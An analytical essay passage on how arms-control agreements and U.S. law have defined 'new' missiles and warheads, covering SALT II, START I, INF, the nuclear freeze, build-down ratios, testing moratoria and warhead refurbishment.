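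The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from February 1987, cites a pattern of Soviet violations as the primary reason. These included the SS-25, the encryption, and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, which the United States said broke the treaty on missile defences. The administration had also accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a cap of 2,504 missile launchers and bombers.

Reagan gave several reasons unrelated to violations. He said the treaty was flawed, unratified and past its intended expiry, that the Soviet build-up was continuing, and that the Soviet Union was not negotiating seriously on deep reductions. Reagan (1986), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders*, added that the two SALT agreements had "codified" a major arms build-up and that Soviet warheads and bombs had quadrupled since 1972. Some of his officials doubted the record of violations. One called the December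 1985 report a "political document" that lacked balance, according to The Press' *Arms experts fault report* (1985).

The United States also had plans that the one-type limit would eventually have blocked. It had used its allowance on the MX and was developing the Midgetman, a small single-warhead missile. Officials told The Washington Post that developing it broke no rule because the treaty restricted only testing and deployment, and the missile was far from its first flight. With so many motives involved, the SS-25 dispute cannot explain much of Reagan's decision.

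### The START I revision

START I, signed by the two countries in July 1991, allowed any number of new ICBM types except heavy ones. The treaty still had to define a new type because it counted each missile as carrying the number of warheads set for its type, and a new type could be given its own number. Its definition still relied on listed features but changed most of the margins.

| Feature | New under SALT II | New under START I |
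|---|---|---|
| Stages or propellant | Any change | Any change |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | 5% or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, if the first stage's length also changes by 5% or more |

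The throw-weight rule changed most. Under START I, a country could raise the invented missile's throw-weight from 1,000 to 1,900 kilograms without creating a new type, provided that its other features stayed within their margins. An increase of that size, 90 percent, was the most damaging figure in the American case against the SS-25 under SALT II. An inspector can measure the length of a first stage directly, whereas throw-weight usually has to be calculated from test flights.

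Each missile was compared with every type the country had previously declared. If a country made an existing missile nine percent heavier and then made that version nine percent heavier again, the second version would be about 19 percent above the declared weight and would therefore count as new. A country could create a new baseline for comparison only by openly declaring a new type.

Each government also gave the other the weights and dimensions of its missiles, and inspectors could check the dimensions on site. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that the two countries had agreed in December 1989 on how to take the measurements. START I banned encrypting telemetry in most test flights and required each country to hand over recordings of the data. In a dispute like the one over the SS-13, the Americans would have started from a declared throw-weight and Soviet recordings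 instead of whatever signals they could intercept.

Spare capacity remained a problem. In the 1980s Duffy had doubted that the SS-25 could carry even a second warhead, because the equipment to release it would weigh too much. According to FAS, the Soviet Union may have tested the missile with two warheads in 1991 and tested it at least once with four, but it did not pursue the idea. During the START negotiations, the United States pressed for a strict definition of "downloading", the removal of warheads from a missile, because a country may be able to put them back.

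### The RS-24

In May 2007 Russia first tested the RS-24, a missile with several warheads that closely resembled the single-warhead Topol-M. Under START I, Russia could not test or deploy the Topol-M with more than the one warhead the treaty counted for it. Russia presented the RS-24 as a new missile, but American critics argued that it was a Topol-M with extra warheads, which would have made the test a violation. Russia waited to deploy the RS-24 until START I had expired in December 2009.

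Moscow's interest in how its missiles were classified had reversed since the 1980s. SALT II limited new types of missile, so the Soviet Union wanted the SS-25 to count as old. START I let a new type carry more warheads, so Russia wanted the RS-24 to count as new. Wider margins would have helped the Soviet Union in the first case and hurt Russia in the second. Better data could show whether a missile crossed a margin, but a country could still modestly change the first stage to cross it and get a new warhead count.

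A missile's name is a poor guide to whether it counts as new. Kristensen's *Russian ICBM Force Modernization* described Russia's future land-based force as mainly five variants of one missile, the SS-27, the Western name for the Topol-M. In the Western naming system, the RS-24 is the "SS-27 Mod 2", which suggests a modification regardless of the missile's measurements. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, called the later RS-26 a third modification of the RS-12M, the designation Russia had used for the SS-25.

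The argument resumed over the RS-26 missile, also called Rubezh. Critics in Washington said that Russia was fielding a new missile in violation of its agreements and that the United States should refuse further reductions. In response, FAS's *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington* argued that the missile appeared to be a modified RS-24 with intercontinental range, and that continued modernization was a reason to seek further reductions.

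## New weapons inside a falling total: missiles in Europe and the nuclear freeze debate

SALT II and START I defined when an intercontinental missile counted as new, but neither treaty limited the medium-range missiles that could hit targets across Europe. In the early 1980s, the argument over these missiles was mostly about totals. A total can fall while a force improves, if each new weapon does more than the old ones it replaces.

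### Brezhnev's moratorium

The Soviet Union was replacing its old SS-4 and SS-5 missiles with the SS-20. According to NATO's *Quantitative and qualitative improvements to Soviet long range nuclear capability* (1979), the SS-20 was more accurate and mobile than earlier missiles, had a longer range and carried several warheads.

On 16 March 1982 Leonid Brezhnev announced that the Soviet leadership had decided to introduce a unilateral moratorium on deploying medium-range nuclear weapons in the European part of the USSR, partly to set a good example. Neuer Weg (1982), a journal of East Germany's ruling party, printed the main sentence of the announcement in German. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter from a book on arms control, adds that Brezhnev specifically mentioned the SS-20. The moratorium also stopped the replacement of old missiles with new ones in that territory,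 but the Soviet Union kept every SS-20 it had already deployed there.

In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1982), the Reagan administration replied the same day that the offer was "neither unilateral, nor a moratorium". It objected that Brezhnev had left out the land east of the Urals, although SS-20s based there could reach Western Europe. He had also made the halt conditional on NATO stopping its preparations to deploy new missiles. The Soviet Union had already prepared sites for more SS-20s on both sides of the Urals.

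A halt to "deployment" doesn't settle what is allowed at such sites. Crews could arguably finish a base, train there and store equipment without deploying a missile, so the base would be ready when the moratorium ended. In February 1981 Brezhnev had proposed a moratorium on the "establishment" of new facilities for medium-range missiles in Europe, and that wording would more naturally have covered construction.

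American figures suggest the build-up slowed but did not stop. The March 1982 statement listed 300 SS-20s with 900 warheads. In a radio address on 29 October 1983 (Reagan Library, 1983), Reagan put the Soviet lead in longer-range missiles at "over 350 to 0", presumably meaning SS-20s. He also said the Soviet Union had added over 600 SS-20 warheads, or about 200 missiles, since December 1979.

These figures imply that the Soviet Union had roughly 150 SS-20s in December 1979. It then added about 150 in the 27 months before the moratorium, or one every five or six days, and about 50 in the next 19 months, or one every twelve days. These rates are rough because Reagan gave only round minimums. His totals also can't show a breach, because they cover the whole Soviet Union, and new missiles in the Far East would have raised them without affecting the promise about Europe.

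Moscow said it had stopped even earlier. In *SS20 spread 'halted'*, a newspaper report from early 1982, Leonid Zamyatin, a Communist Party spokesman, said the Soviet Union had deployed no SS-20s on European soil since Brezhnev's visit to Bonn in November 1981. He denied Caspar Weinberger's claim that a new one was appearing every five days. Weinberger's rate fits the American totals for the whole Soviet Union, and Zamyatin could still have been right about Europe if the newest missiles had gone to Asia. But if deployment in Europe had already stopped in November, the Soviet Union was only promising in March to continue what it was already doing.

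The Soviet government later claimed that it had fully kept the moratorium and had also applied it to the parts of Asia from which missiles could reach Western Europe. It said it had removed dozens of medium-range missiles from Europe, including every SS-5. Removing the oldest missiles lowered the total and made the remaining force newer on average, even without adding any SS-20s.

Late in 1982 the Soviet Union offered to halve its medium-range missiles. John Nott, the British defence secretary, replied that the Soviets had more than 900 warheads installed and that NATO had no equivalent weapons in place (Hansard 1982). Even after a 50 percent cut, the Soviet Union would have had hundreds of modern warheads, while NATO would have had none of the missiles it was planning.

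### NATO's warhead withdrawals

In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe, each with one warhead. Of these, 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles, which would replace the older Pershing I-A, and 464 were ground-launched cruise missiles. At the same meeting, ministers agreed to withdraw 1,000 American warheads from Europe and to fit the 572 new ones within the reduced total. NATO therefore had to remove another 572 old warheads.

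On 27 October 1983, shortly before the missiles were due to arrive, ministers meeting at Montebello in Canada announced that they would withdraw 1,400 more warheads over several years. NATO's *Annex to the Final Communiqué of the Autumn Ministerial Meeting* puts the combined reduction at 2,400 and commits NATO to also removing one warhead for each new missile warhead it deployed.

Reagan told Americans two days later that NATO would have removed "at least five nuclear weapons for every new missile warhead". Dividing 2,400 by 572 gives 4.2. His figure is right if it includes the 572 warheads withdrawn in exchange for the new ones. That makes 2,972 removed, or 5.2 for each new warhead, for a net reduction of 2,400.

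Reagan also said the withdrawals would reduce American nuclear weapons in Europe by over a third from their 1979 level, which implies a starting total of fewer than 7,200. The table assumes a starting total of 7,000 and full deployment of the new missiles.

| | 1979 | With the first withdrawal | With both withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads | 7,000 | 6,000 | 4,600 |
| New long-range warheads | 0 | 572 | 572 |
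| Other warheads | 7,000 | 5,428 | 4,028 |
| Share that is new | 0% | 9.5% | 12.4% |

NATO was counting every nuclear warhead in its European stockpile, whatever its range, and by that measure the reduction was real and large. But Moscow was most concerned about NATO's land-based, long-range missiles in Europe, which would increase from zero in 1979 to 572.

Reagan contrasted NATO's withdrawals with the 600 warheads the Soviet Union had added on SS-20 missiles and concluded that the arms race had "only one participant". He was comparing NATO's whole stockpile with a single type of Soviet missile. In modern long-range missiles alone, NATO planned to add 572 warheads, and the Soviet Union had added somewhat more than 600 since 1979 to those it already had. NATO (1983) still cited its withdrawals as proof of restraint in its December communiqué and urged the Soviet Union not to substitute "declaratory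 proposals for deeds".

Critics of the deployment mostly objected to the new missiles rather than to the total number of warheads. Pugwash (1984), an international organization of scientists, recommended in June 1983 that NATO postpone deployment and keep negotiating. It argued that NATO's show of resolve "practically ensured" an equal show from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, which did announce countermeasures. The Soviet Union said that placing the missiles in Europe defeated the purpose of negotiating about them, an objection that, like Pugwash's, did not depend on how many old warheads NATO withdrew.

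The ministers at Montebello also wanted to improve the weapons that remained. In Parliament four years later, a defence minister confirmed that NATO had cut the 1,400 warheads without any agreement with the Warsaw Pact, and had decided at the same time to keep the remaining weapons survivable and effective (Hansard, 1987). The detailed proposals were confidential, according to Hansard's *nuclear weapons*, so the public could see that the total was falling but not how the remaining weapons were changing.

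### The freeze resolution and its amendments

Many Americans wanted a freeze that would stop improvements to nuclear weapons as well as growth in their number. Randall Forsberg, director of a defence research institute in Massachusetts, had started the campaign with a memorandum in 1980. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution asking the United States and the Soviet Union to decide when and how to freeze "the testing, production and further deployment of nuclear warheads, missiles and other delivery systems". The two countries were to pay special attention to destabilizing weapons, then pursue reductions "through annual percentages or equally effective means".

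The Congressional Research Service (1982) described the resolution as a call for an immediate freeze, but the text left the timing to the two governments. It also didn't address repair or replacement. Read literally, a ban on production would stop a factory from building an identical replacement for a worn-out missile.

Forsberg's own, more specific version banned modernization but allowed each country to repair old missiles and aircraft or replace them with others of the same type. A navy could replace its submarines one for one if the new ones carried only existing missiles. The 1972 agreement had also allowed one-for-one exchanges of launchers, but under it the new submarines could carry better missiles.

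Supporters estimated that both countries could maintain their forces for 20 to 30 years with spare parts and replacement tritium. The American B-52 bombers delivered in 1960–62 could fly into the next century if the air force had spare parts, and it could reopen production lines for parts that ran out. Tritium, a radioactive gas used in thermonuclear weapons, has a half-life of about 12 years, so a warhead loses roughly a quarter of its supply in five years. The freeze could therefore allow reactors to make more tritium under safeguards.

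The Soviet Union proposed a similar exemption at the United Nations in October 1983. Under the proposal, countries could replace deployed weapons within the limits of "the normal requirements of operation" and could test only delivery systems they had already deployed. The General Assembly passed the resolution, but no one defined normal requirements.

The freeze lost in the House of Representatives by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, and the House debated it again the next year. Samuel Stratton, a Democrat, offered an amendment and warned that without it the freeze would cripple the American deterrent within a few years. Edward Markey, who had introduced the House version of the freeze, replied that Reagan's supporters might want to build the MX and the submarine-launched Trident, but "we don't want to build them" (*Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, a newspaper report).

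The House passed a heavily amended nuclear freeze resolution on 4 May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. One amendment required negotiators to provide for "a vigorous program of research, development, and safety-related improvements" so that American forces would not become inferior to Soviet ones. Under another provision, submarines did not count as delivery systems, so both countries could still build new ones. The freeze would end if reductions did not follow within a set period.

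The word "safety" narrows the exemption less than it seems to. Redesigning a missile's electronics to prevent an accidental launch might also make its guidance more accurate, and the amendment did not specify whether the safety purpose would permit the whole change. Both sides claimed victory, supporters because the freeze still came before reductions and opponents because of what they had added. That October, the Senate set Kennedy's proposal aside by 58 votes to 40.

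A rival resolution from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner reversed the order, calling for reductions to equal levels first and a freeze afterwards. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* explained that this would let the United States go ahead with its new missiles in Europe. Freezing first would have blocked those missiles while leaving the SS-20s in place.

### Two old warheads for one new one

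The "build-down" was a compromise that would let a country modernize if it gave up more than one old weapon for each new one. Senator William Cohen proposed it in January 1983. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records a later wording, under which each country would eliminate two nuclear warheads "for each one newly deployed".

Suppose a country has 7,000 warheads, adds 500 new ones and retires 1,000 old ones. It then has 6,500, of which 7.7 percent are new. The table repeats this exchange.

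| Exchanges completed | Total | Old | New | Share that is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 6,500 | 6,000 | 500 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| 7 | 3,500 | 0 | 3,500 | 100% |

After seven exchanges, the country has halved its total and replaced its entire force. Whether that force is weaker depends on what a new warhead can do. If each new warhead is worth three old ones by some military measure, the first exchange raises the force's strength from 7,000 units to 7,500. A two-for-one rule reduces strength only if a new weapon is worth less than two old ones. An AI developer that had to retire two models for each new one could comply by retiring two it no longer needed.

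Requiring a country to retire fewer old warheads for each new one can also lead to more modernization. If a country with 7,000 warheads had to retire three for every two it added, it would have to add 4,000 new warheads to bring its total down to 5,000, and 80 percent of the remaining force would be new. If it had to retire two for each one it added, it would reach 5,000 after adding only 2,000.

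The ratio also needs a unit. Lehman complained in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear Forces* that Cohen's "weapons" could mean either warheads or the missiles and bombers that carry them. If it meant missiles and bombers, the number of warheads could rise sharply as both countries replaced single-warhead missiles with multiple-warhead ones.

An attached Pentagon paper calculated that the United States would have to retire 1,660 missiles and bombers to deploy the 830 new ones it planned. If bombers in storage counted, the American total would fall from 2,273 to 1,443, of which 58 percent would be new. If they did not count, it might fall from 1,929 to 1,099. The Soviet Union could stay at about 2,400 because it had already modernized. The Pentagon had reason to make the plan look burdensome, but its basic point holds that requiring retirements for new weapons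 favours a country that modernized before the rule began.

### The ratios Reagan considered

In September 1983, Reagan's national security adviser, Clark, sent him a paper whose preferred option was a fixed annual cut (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Clark)*). Each country would remove about 5 percent of its starting total of ballistic missile warheads, or some 440, each year until it reached 5,000. Both would start at 8,800 under the SALT counting rules, so this would take a little over eight years.

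The counting rules treated each missile as carrying the most warheads its type had carried in a test. The United States actually had 7,300 warheads deployed and the Soviet Union 7,900. The paper predicted that critics would accuse it of offering to cut 1,500 American warheads that did not exist. Its proposed reply was that only the maximum could be verified, and that reaching 5,000 real warheads was what mattered.

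The paper also gave two options that tied cuts to modernization, to use only if Congress demanded more. The first would retire three old warheads for every two new ones. The second would retire two for one on land-based missiles and three for two on submarine missiles. Under either option, a country would have to make the larger of the reductions required by the ratio and the annual percentage. If it deployed 600 new warheads in a year at three for two, it would retire 900, a net cut of 300, and then have to remove another 140 to reach the required 440.

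The annual minimum fixed a weakness in Cohen's idea, which never required a country to reduce if it deployed nothing new. But without a ratio, the annual cut did not limit modernization, so a country could reach 5,000 with an entirely new force. Clark told Reagan that one test of the plan was whether it would win enough political support "to protect the modernization program".

The drafters also had the practical concern that "modernization" would be hard to define, negotiate and verify, and they listed ways the Soviet Union could exploit the definition. It could ask to exempt improvements to deployed systems, then field successors and call them improvements. It could apply the rule only to missiles first tested after the agreement took effect, which would exempt several that were nearly complete. Or it could accept the ratio and defer modernization, since its forces were generally newer.

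Reagan announced "a series of build-down proposals" on 4 October, in remarks published by the Reagan Library (1983). He promised specific provisions for missile warheads and a parallel build-down of bombers, but gave no ratios in public.

### Whether replacement makes a force safer

The best argument for replacement was that some old weapons were dangerous to keep. A missile in a vulnerable silo gives its owner a reason to fire early in a crisis, before an attack destroys it. The United States planned to base the Midgetman so that it would be harder to attack, and a freeze would have stopped that missile. Critics also pointed out that Forsberg's freeze left air defences and anti-submarine weapons free to improve, so bombers and submarines that were safe in 1983 might not stay safe.

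Freeze supporters answered that new weapons were the main source of the danger. Accurate missiles such as the MX and Pershing II could threaten the other side's retaliatory forces, and the Soviet Union would build its own in response. They thought a ban on missile tests would help, because each side would gradually lose confidence in its ability to carry out a precise first strike, while existing forces could still retaliate. A complete halt would also be easier to check, since inspectors who found an active production line would not have to work out whether it was making permitted replacements.

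That last advantage shrinks once the freeze allows replacement, because a factory making identical missiles looks much like one making slightly better ones. The supporters' own plan required a clear line between maintenance and modernization, and critics expected negotiations over that line to take years.

The Trident II submarine missile appeared in both arguments. Its longer range would let submarines hide in more of the ocean, which made the American deterrent more survivable. Its accuracy would let it attack Soviet silos. Someone who accepted the safety case but feared a first strike would have wanted the range without the accuracy, but the build-down's ratio would have required retiring the same number of old warheads for either improvement, and a strict freeze would have forbidden both.

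### The elimination of a whole class

Reagan (1981), in *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons*, offered to cancel NATO's deployment of medium-range missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its own, an offer known as the zero option. The talks broke down in 1983, but on 8 December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. *NATO Double-Track Decision*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on iiab.live, describes the treaty as requiring the destruction of all middle-range weapons, but it eliminated only the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

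Because the treaty set the limit at zero, nobody had to decide whether an SS-20 was a fair replacement for an SS-4, or how many old warheads should be retired in exchange for a Pershing II. An improved version of a banned missile was also banned. The treaty still had to define which missiles it covered, but it could do so by range and by whether they were launched from land, without comparing each missile with its predecessor.

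Weapons outside that boundary could still change. NATO kept its shorter-range nuclear weapons and its Montebello plans to improve them. A British minister told Parliament that the INF agreement would reduce the stockpile further, while the proposals for improving the remaining weapons stayed secret.

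## Refurbished or new: nuclear warheads under a testing moratorium

Like the INF Treaty, a moratorium on nuclear testing sets a limit of zero, but the governments that have observed one never agreed on what counts as a test. A testing moratorium also stops only one of the activities the freeze campaign opposed. A country that has stopped testing can still produce warheads. It then has to decide whether a warhead it rebuilds without a test is the old weapon or a new one.

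### The experiments of 1960 and 1961

The United States voluntarily suspended nuclear tests on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union joined after two more tests in November. In June 1959, designers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory warned that several warheads in or near service might not be safe in an accident. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how the laboratory investigated the problem during the moratorium.

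In a fission weapon, conventional explosive compresses a core of plutonium or enriched uranium until it sustains a rapidly growing chain reaction. Designers wanted every warhead to be "one-point safe", so that a crash that set off the explosive at a single point would release no appreciable nuclear energy. Most early bombs kept the core and the explosive at least partly separate, but designs from the mid-1950s made this separation difficult or impossible. The 1959 analysis suggested that safety depended heavily on where the explosive first went off. This raised doubts about the safety of four weapon systems, and the military halted some production and severely restricted handling.

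A redesign seemed to require nuclear tests. Los Alamos instead proposed "hydronuclear" experiments, which used real explosive but far too little plutonium or uranium for a nuclear explosion. The staff would start with an amount that could not react, add a little more in each firing, and stop before the energy released reached an agreed limit. They could use the results to estimate how the complete warhead would behave.

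President Dwight Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experiments" during the suspension. His officials limited the energy released to that of one pound of high explosive. On 31 December Los Alamos was told that he had approved the series and that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium. The laboratory carried out 35 experiments, beginning on 12 January 1960, and the Livermore laboratory carried out fewer in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released as much energy as 0.4 pounds of explosive, and those in the first few months released at most the equivalent of about a thousandth of a pound.

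Officials had no treaty text to interpret. Nobody had discussed experiments this small when the moratorium began, so the government made its rule after it needed an exception. Thorn and Westervelt also say that nobody had officially defined a nuclear explosion. They suggest that an experiment should count as one only if it releases fission energy per gram at least comparable to that of high explosive. Under that definition, an experiment using three kilograms of plutonium (an invented figure) could release almost as much energy as three kilograms of high explosive, about 16 times the largest Los Alamos result, without counting as a nuclear explosion.

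The Carter administration later considered the same question while negotiating a complete test ban with Britain and the Soviet Union. It decided that the ban should allow such experiments to release as much energy as 100 pounds of explosive, 250 times the release in the largest Los Alamos experiment. With three kilograms of plutonium, a 100-pound release would be about 15 times the level at which Thorn and Westervelt would call it an explosion.

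The experiments' purpose gives the 1959 exception some support. They could contribute almost nothing to the design of new boosted weapons, the more efficient kind that the United States was then introducing. But the work preserved skills that Los Alamos needed when testing resumed, so it indirectly helped the suspended activity, as small AI research runs can during a pause. The government kept the experiments quiet, and Eisenhower's science adviser was the first to discuss them publicly, in a 1976 memoir, so the Soviet Union presumably had no chance to object.

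The experiments showed how to make one warhead safer, and Los Alamos could use the new design because the laboratory had fully tested it before the moratorium. In a later bomber crash at Palomares in Spain, the explosive in one weapon detonated and scattered plutonium without a nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt say that a nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the change, though they don't give the probability. For another warhead, the experiments pointed to a safe design with an unknown yield, and the laboratory had to wait for testing to resume in late 1961. Thorn and Westervelt worked for a laboratory with an interest in testing, but this second case is good evidence that a halt can delay a safety repair.

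### The moratorium since 1992

The United States conducted its last nuclear test, Divider, in September 1992. Congress then passed an amendment by three senators, including Mark Hatfield, who had also sponsored the freeze resolution. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the amendment as a temporary, unilateral moratorium on underground testing. The provision now in the U.S. Code, *Testing of nuclear weapons*, bars underground tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the ban is lifted.

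India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea later. On a plain reading, the U.S. legal ban ended with the first of those tests, and the United States has since refrained from testing as a matter of presidential policy. A U.S. Senate bill from November 2025, the *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (2025), would require Congress to approve any return to "explosive nuclear testing". Only foreign tests conducted after the new law took effect would count toward lifting the ban.

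The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 but never ratified it, and the treaty has not entered into force. It bans any nuclear explosion but does not define the term. The United States interprets the ban as "zero yield", meaning that no experiment may produce a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If 100 splits lead on average to 90 more, then 81, the reaction dies out after about 1,000 in total. This reaction is subcritical, and the zero-yield standard allows it. If 100 splits lead to 110, then 121, the reaction is supercritical and grows until the material flies apart. Both release some nuclear energy, so "zero" describes the type of reaction more accurately than the amount of energy.

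Most of the Los Alamos experiments would be legal under this standard, because only a few reached criticality. The largest would be forbidden, even though it released less energy than half a pound of explosive. The United States therefore holds itself to a stricter rule now than it did in 1960.

Russia and China have also declared moratoria, but the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, reports that neither has specified what it considers a test. Distinguishing ordinary fission in a subcritical mass from a self-sustaining reaction is also technically difficult, according to an article in Iran Daily. Two governments could therefore run different experiments and both claim to have stopped testing.

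### What testing "on an equal basis" would mean

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump wrote that, because other countries were testing, he had ordered the Department of War to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department looks after the warheads, said the plan involved "systems tests" and "noncritical explosions". ExchangeMonitor's *Trump* (2025) quotes him as saying that these would check whether a weapon's other parts produced the right geometry. The United States already ran subcritical experiments in Nevada, so by Wright's account the order may not have changed much.

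The State Department then gave the phrase a broader meaning. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary for arms control, said in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that violated those countries' own moratoria. DiNanno accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to Space War, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that an equal basis "presumes a response to a prior standard", set by China or Russia. Yeaw ruled out a return to multi-megaton tests in the atmosphere.

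If foreign tests set the standard for American ones, the size of an American test depends on uncertain estimates of foreign yields. A station in Kazakhstan recorded a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 on the day of the alleged Chinese test. The Hoover Institution says that if it was a nuclear explosion, its yield would have been about 20 tons under standard testing practices. Yeaw estimated 10 tons, or more if China had muffled the signal.

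The organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network could not confirm a nuclear test. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes the organization's head, Robert Floyd, as saying that the network can identify tests from about 500 tonnes and that two events that day were far smaller. An ambassador quoted by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) denied the accusation and cited Floyd's finding that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. That finding is weak evidence for China's denial, since the network could not have identified a test of 10 or 20 tons. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it enters into force.

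| Experiment or limit | Approximate explosive equivalent |
|---|---|
| Largest Los Alamos experiment, 1961 | 0.18 kilograms |
| Ceiling for the 1960–61 series | 0.45 kilograms |
| Supercritical tests that the United States might run to match Russia's | Up to 2 kilograms |
| Carter administration's proposed limit | 45 kilograms |
| Alleged Chinese test, 2020 | 10 to 20 tons, possibly more |
| Smallest test the monitoring network can reliably identify | 500 tonnes |
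| Limit in the 1974 treaty on underground tests | 150,000 tons |

The choice of standard also affects what a country can learn from testing. A 2012 National Research Council report, cited by the Hoover Institution, found that tests of a few kilograms or less would have limited value for the United States, given its other research tools. Tests of 1 to 100 tons would help the United States, Russia and China check their design software and develop low-yield weapons. For new strategic warheads outside their past experience, these countries would probably still need several much larger tests. No American official has claimed a technical need to resume testing, so the case for resuming rests on parity with Russia and China.

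In March 2026 DiNanno said, "We're still assessing" (Salem 2026, *State Department arms control head*). By August Yeaw was defending preparations to resume explosive testing (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, set off a large explosion under Nevada. NNSA (2026) described it as a chemical experiment to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* (Türkiye Gazetesi) reported in October that the explosive sat in a cavity about 300 metres down, which imitated a way of muffling a test, and that Washington had still not stated clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

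### The legal definition of a new warhead

Warheads age whether or not anyone tests them, and technicians have to replace the parts that wear out. A U.S. Department of Defense glossary describes taking warheads apart to exchange components as part of scheduled maintenance. The Arms Control Association (2010) asked whether an old design with newly made parts counts as new, and whether a new design that does an old job can count as old.

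A 2002 defence law, now in the U.S. Code as *Requirements for specific request for new or modified nuclear weapons*, defines a new nuclear weapon as one with a pit or canned subassembly that was neither in the stockpile nor in production on 2 December 2002. The pit is the plutonium part of the first of a modern warhead's two nuclear stages, and the canned subassembly holds the uranium and lithium deuteride of the second. Congress moved the provision to another part of the code in December 2025 but kept the date.

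One new core component makes the weapon new, but other changes don't, however many there are. If engineers combine a pit from one old warhead with a canned subassembly from another, the weapon is not new, even if that combination has never existed before, because both components were in the 2002 stockpile. Unlike SALT II's five-percent test for missiles, this definition requires no measurements.

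The text leaves some doubt about newly made copies. On a literal reading, a pit made in 2026 was not "in" the stockpile in 2002. Congress presumably meant the type of component, since otherwise every replacement pit would create a new weapon, but this isn't explicit.

A weapon falls into a separate category, "modified," if someone alters an old pit or canned subassembly to meet a military requirement that the weapon did not originally have. A change to the core that only prevents accidents would probably not qualify. The law once explicitly exempted life-extension work and changes made solely for safety or reliability, but Congress removed those exemptions in 2009, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

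The law allows new or modified weapons, but the energy secretary must specifically request the money, and Congress must authorize it, before development goes beyond an early study phase. Whether a warhead counts as new or modified therefore determines how much scrutiny it gets, whereas under SALT II, a missile that counted as new could violate the treaty.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The Reliable Replacement Warhead was hard to classify as either refurbished or new. Congress first funded the programme for the 2005 budget year, with support from David Hobson, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee responsible for the weapons laboratories' budget. Cold War designers had tried to get the greatest yield from the least weight, which left little margin for error as parts aged. The replacement would be somewhat heavier, simpler to make and harder to set off by accident, and its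 designers expected to certify it without a nuclear test.

Supporters also argued that replacement warheads would permit a smaller stockpile. Suppose a country deploys 2,000 warheads and keeps 2,000 in reserve in case one type fails (the figures are invented). If it trusted its replacements and could build more of them quickly, it might need only 500 in reserve, and its total would fall from 4,000 to 2,500. It would still deploy 2,000 warheads, and eventually all of them would be replacements.

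Critics said the warhead was really a new weapon, and under the 2002 definition they had a strong case if its core came from outside the old stockpile. They also doubted that it was needed. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed the laboratories' work on ageing and found that the plutonium in most warhead types would last at least a century. Critics feared that replacing tested warheads with an untested one would eventually create pressure to resume testing. The 1960 experiments support that concern, since Los Alamos had identified a safer design for one warhead but couldn't establish its yield without a test. Supporters could answer that computer models and laboratory experiments had improved greatly since then.

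The government chose a Livermore design in March 2007, partly because it was closer to designs the laboratory had tested. That December Congress refused to fund further development for 2008. Its budget committees first wanted the administration to explain what the weapons were for and how many the country needed. JASON had also said that the plan for certifying the warhead needed more work. Congress withheld funding again for 2009, and Barack Obama's first budget ended the programme. These decisions did not settle whether an untested warhead could ever be more reliable than an old one.

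### The 2010 policy and the B61-12

Obama's Nuclear Posture Review, published in April 2010, committed the United States not to develop new nuclear warheads. It allowed refurbishing warheads, reusing nuclear components from other warheads, and replacing nuclear components, but only with designs based on ones the country had already tested. It gave strong preference to refurbishment and reuse, and required specific approval from the president and Congress for replacement. It also barred life-extension work from supporting new military missions or providing new military capabilities.

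The Arms Control Association had reported that the review would probably adopt Congress's definition, but its conditions gave different results.

| Change to a warhead | Under the statute | Under the 2010 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Remake worn parts to the old design | Not new | Allowed |
| Combine core components from two warhead types in the 2002 stockpile | Not new | Allowed |
| Use a core tested in the 1980s but never put into service | New | Allowed with special approval |
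| Use a core unrelated to any tested design | New | Barred |
| Add better guidance to an old core | Not new | Barred if it provides a new military capability |

The dispute over the B61-12, a refurbished bomb that replaced several older versions of the B61, was about the last row of the table. The bomb has the core of an earlier version and a new tail kit that steers it towards its target. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists argued that the added accuracy gave it a new military capability. The US government replied that the bomb performed existing missions and let the country keep fewer types of bomb.

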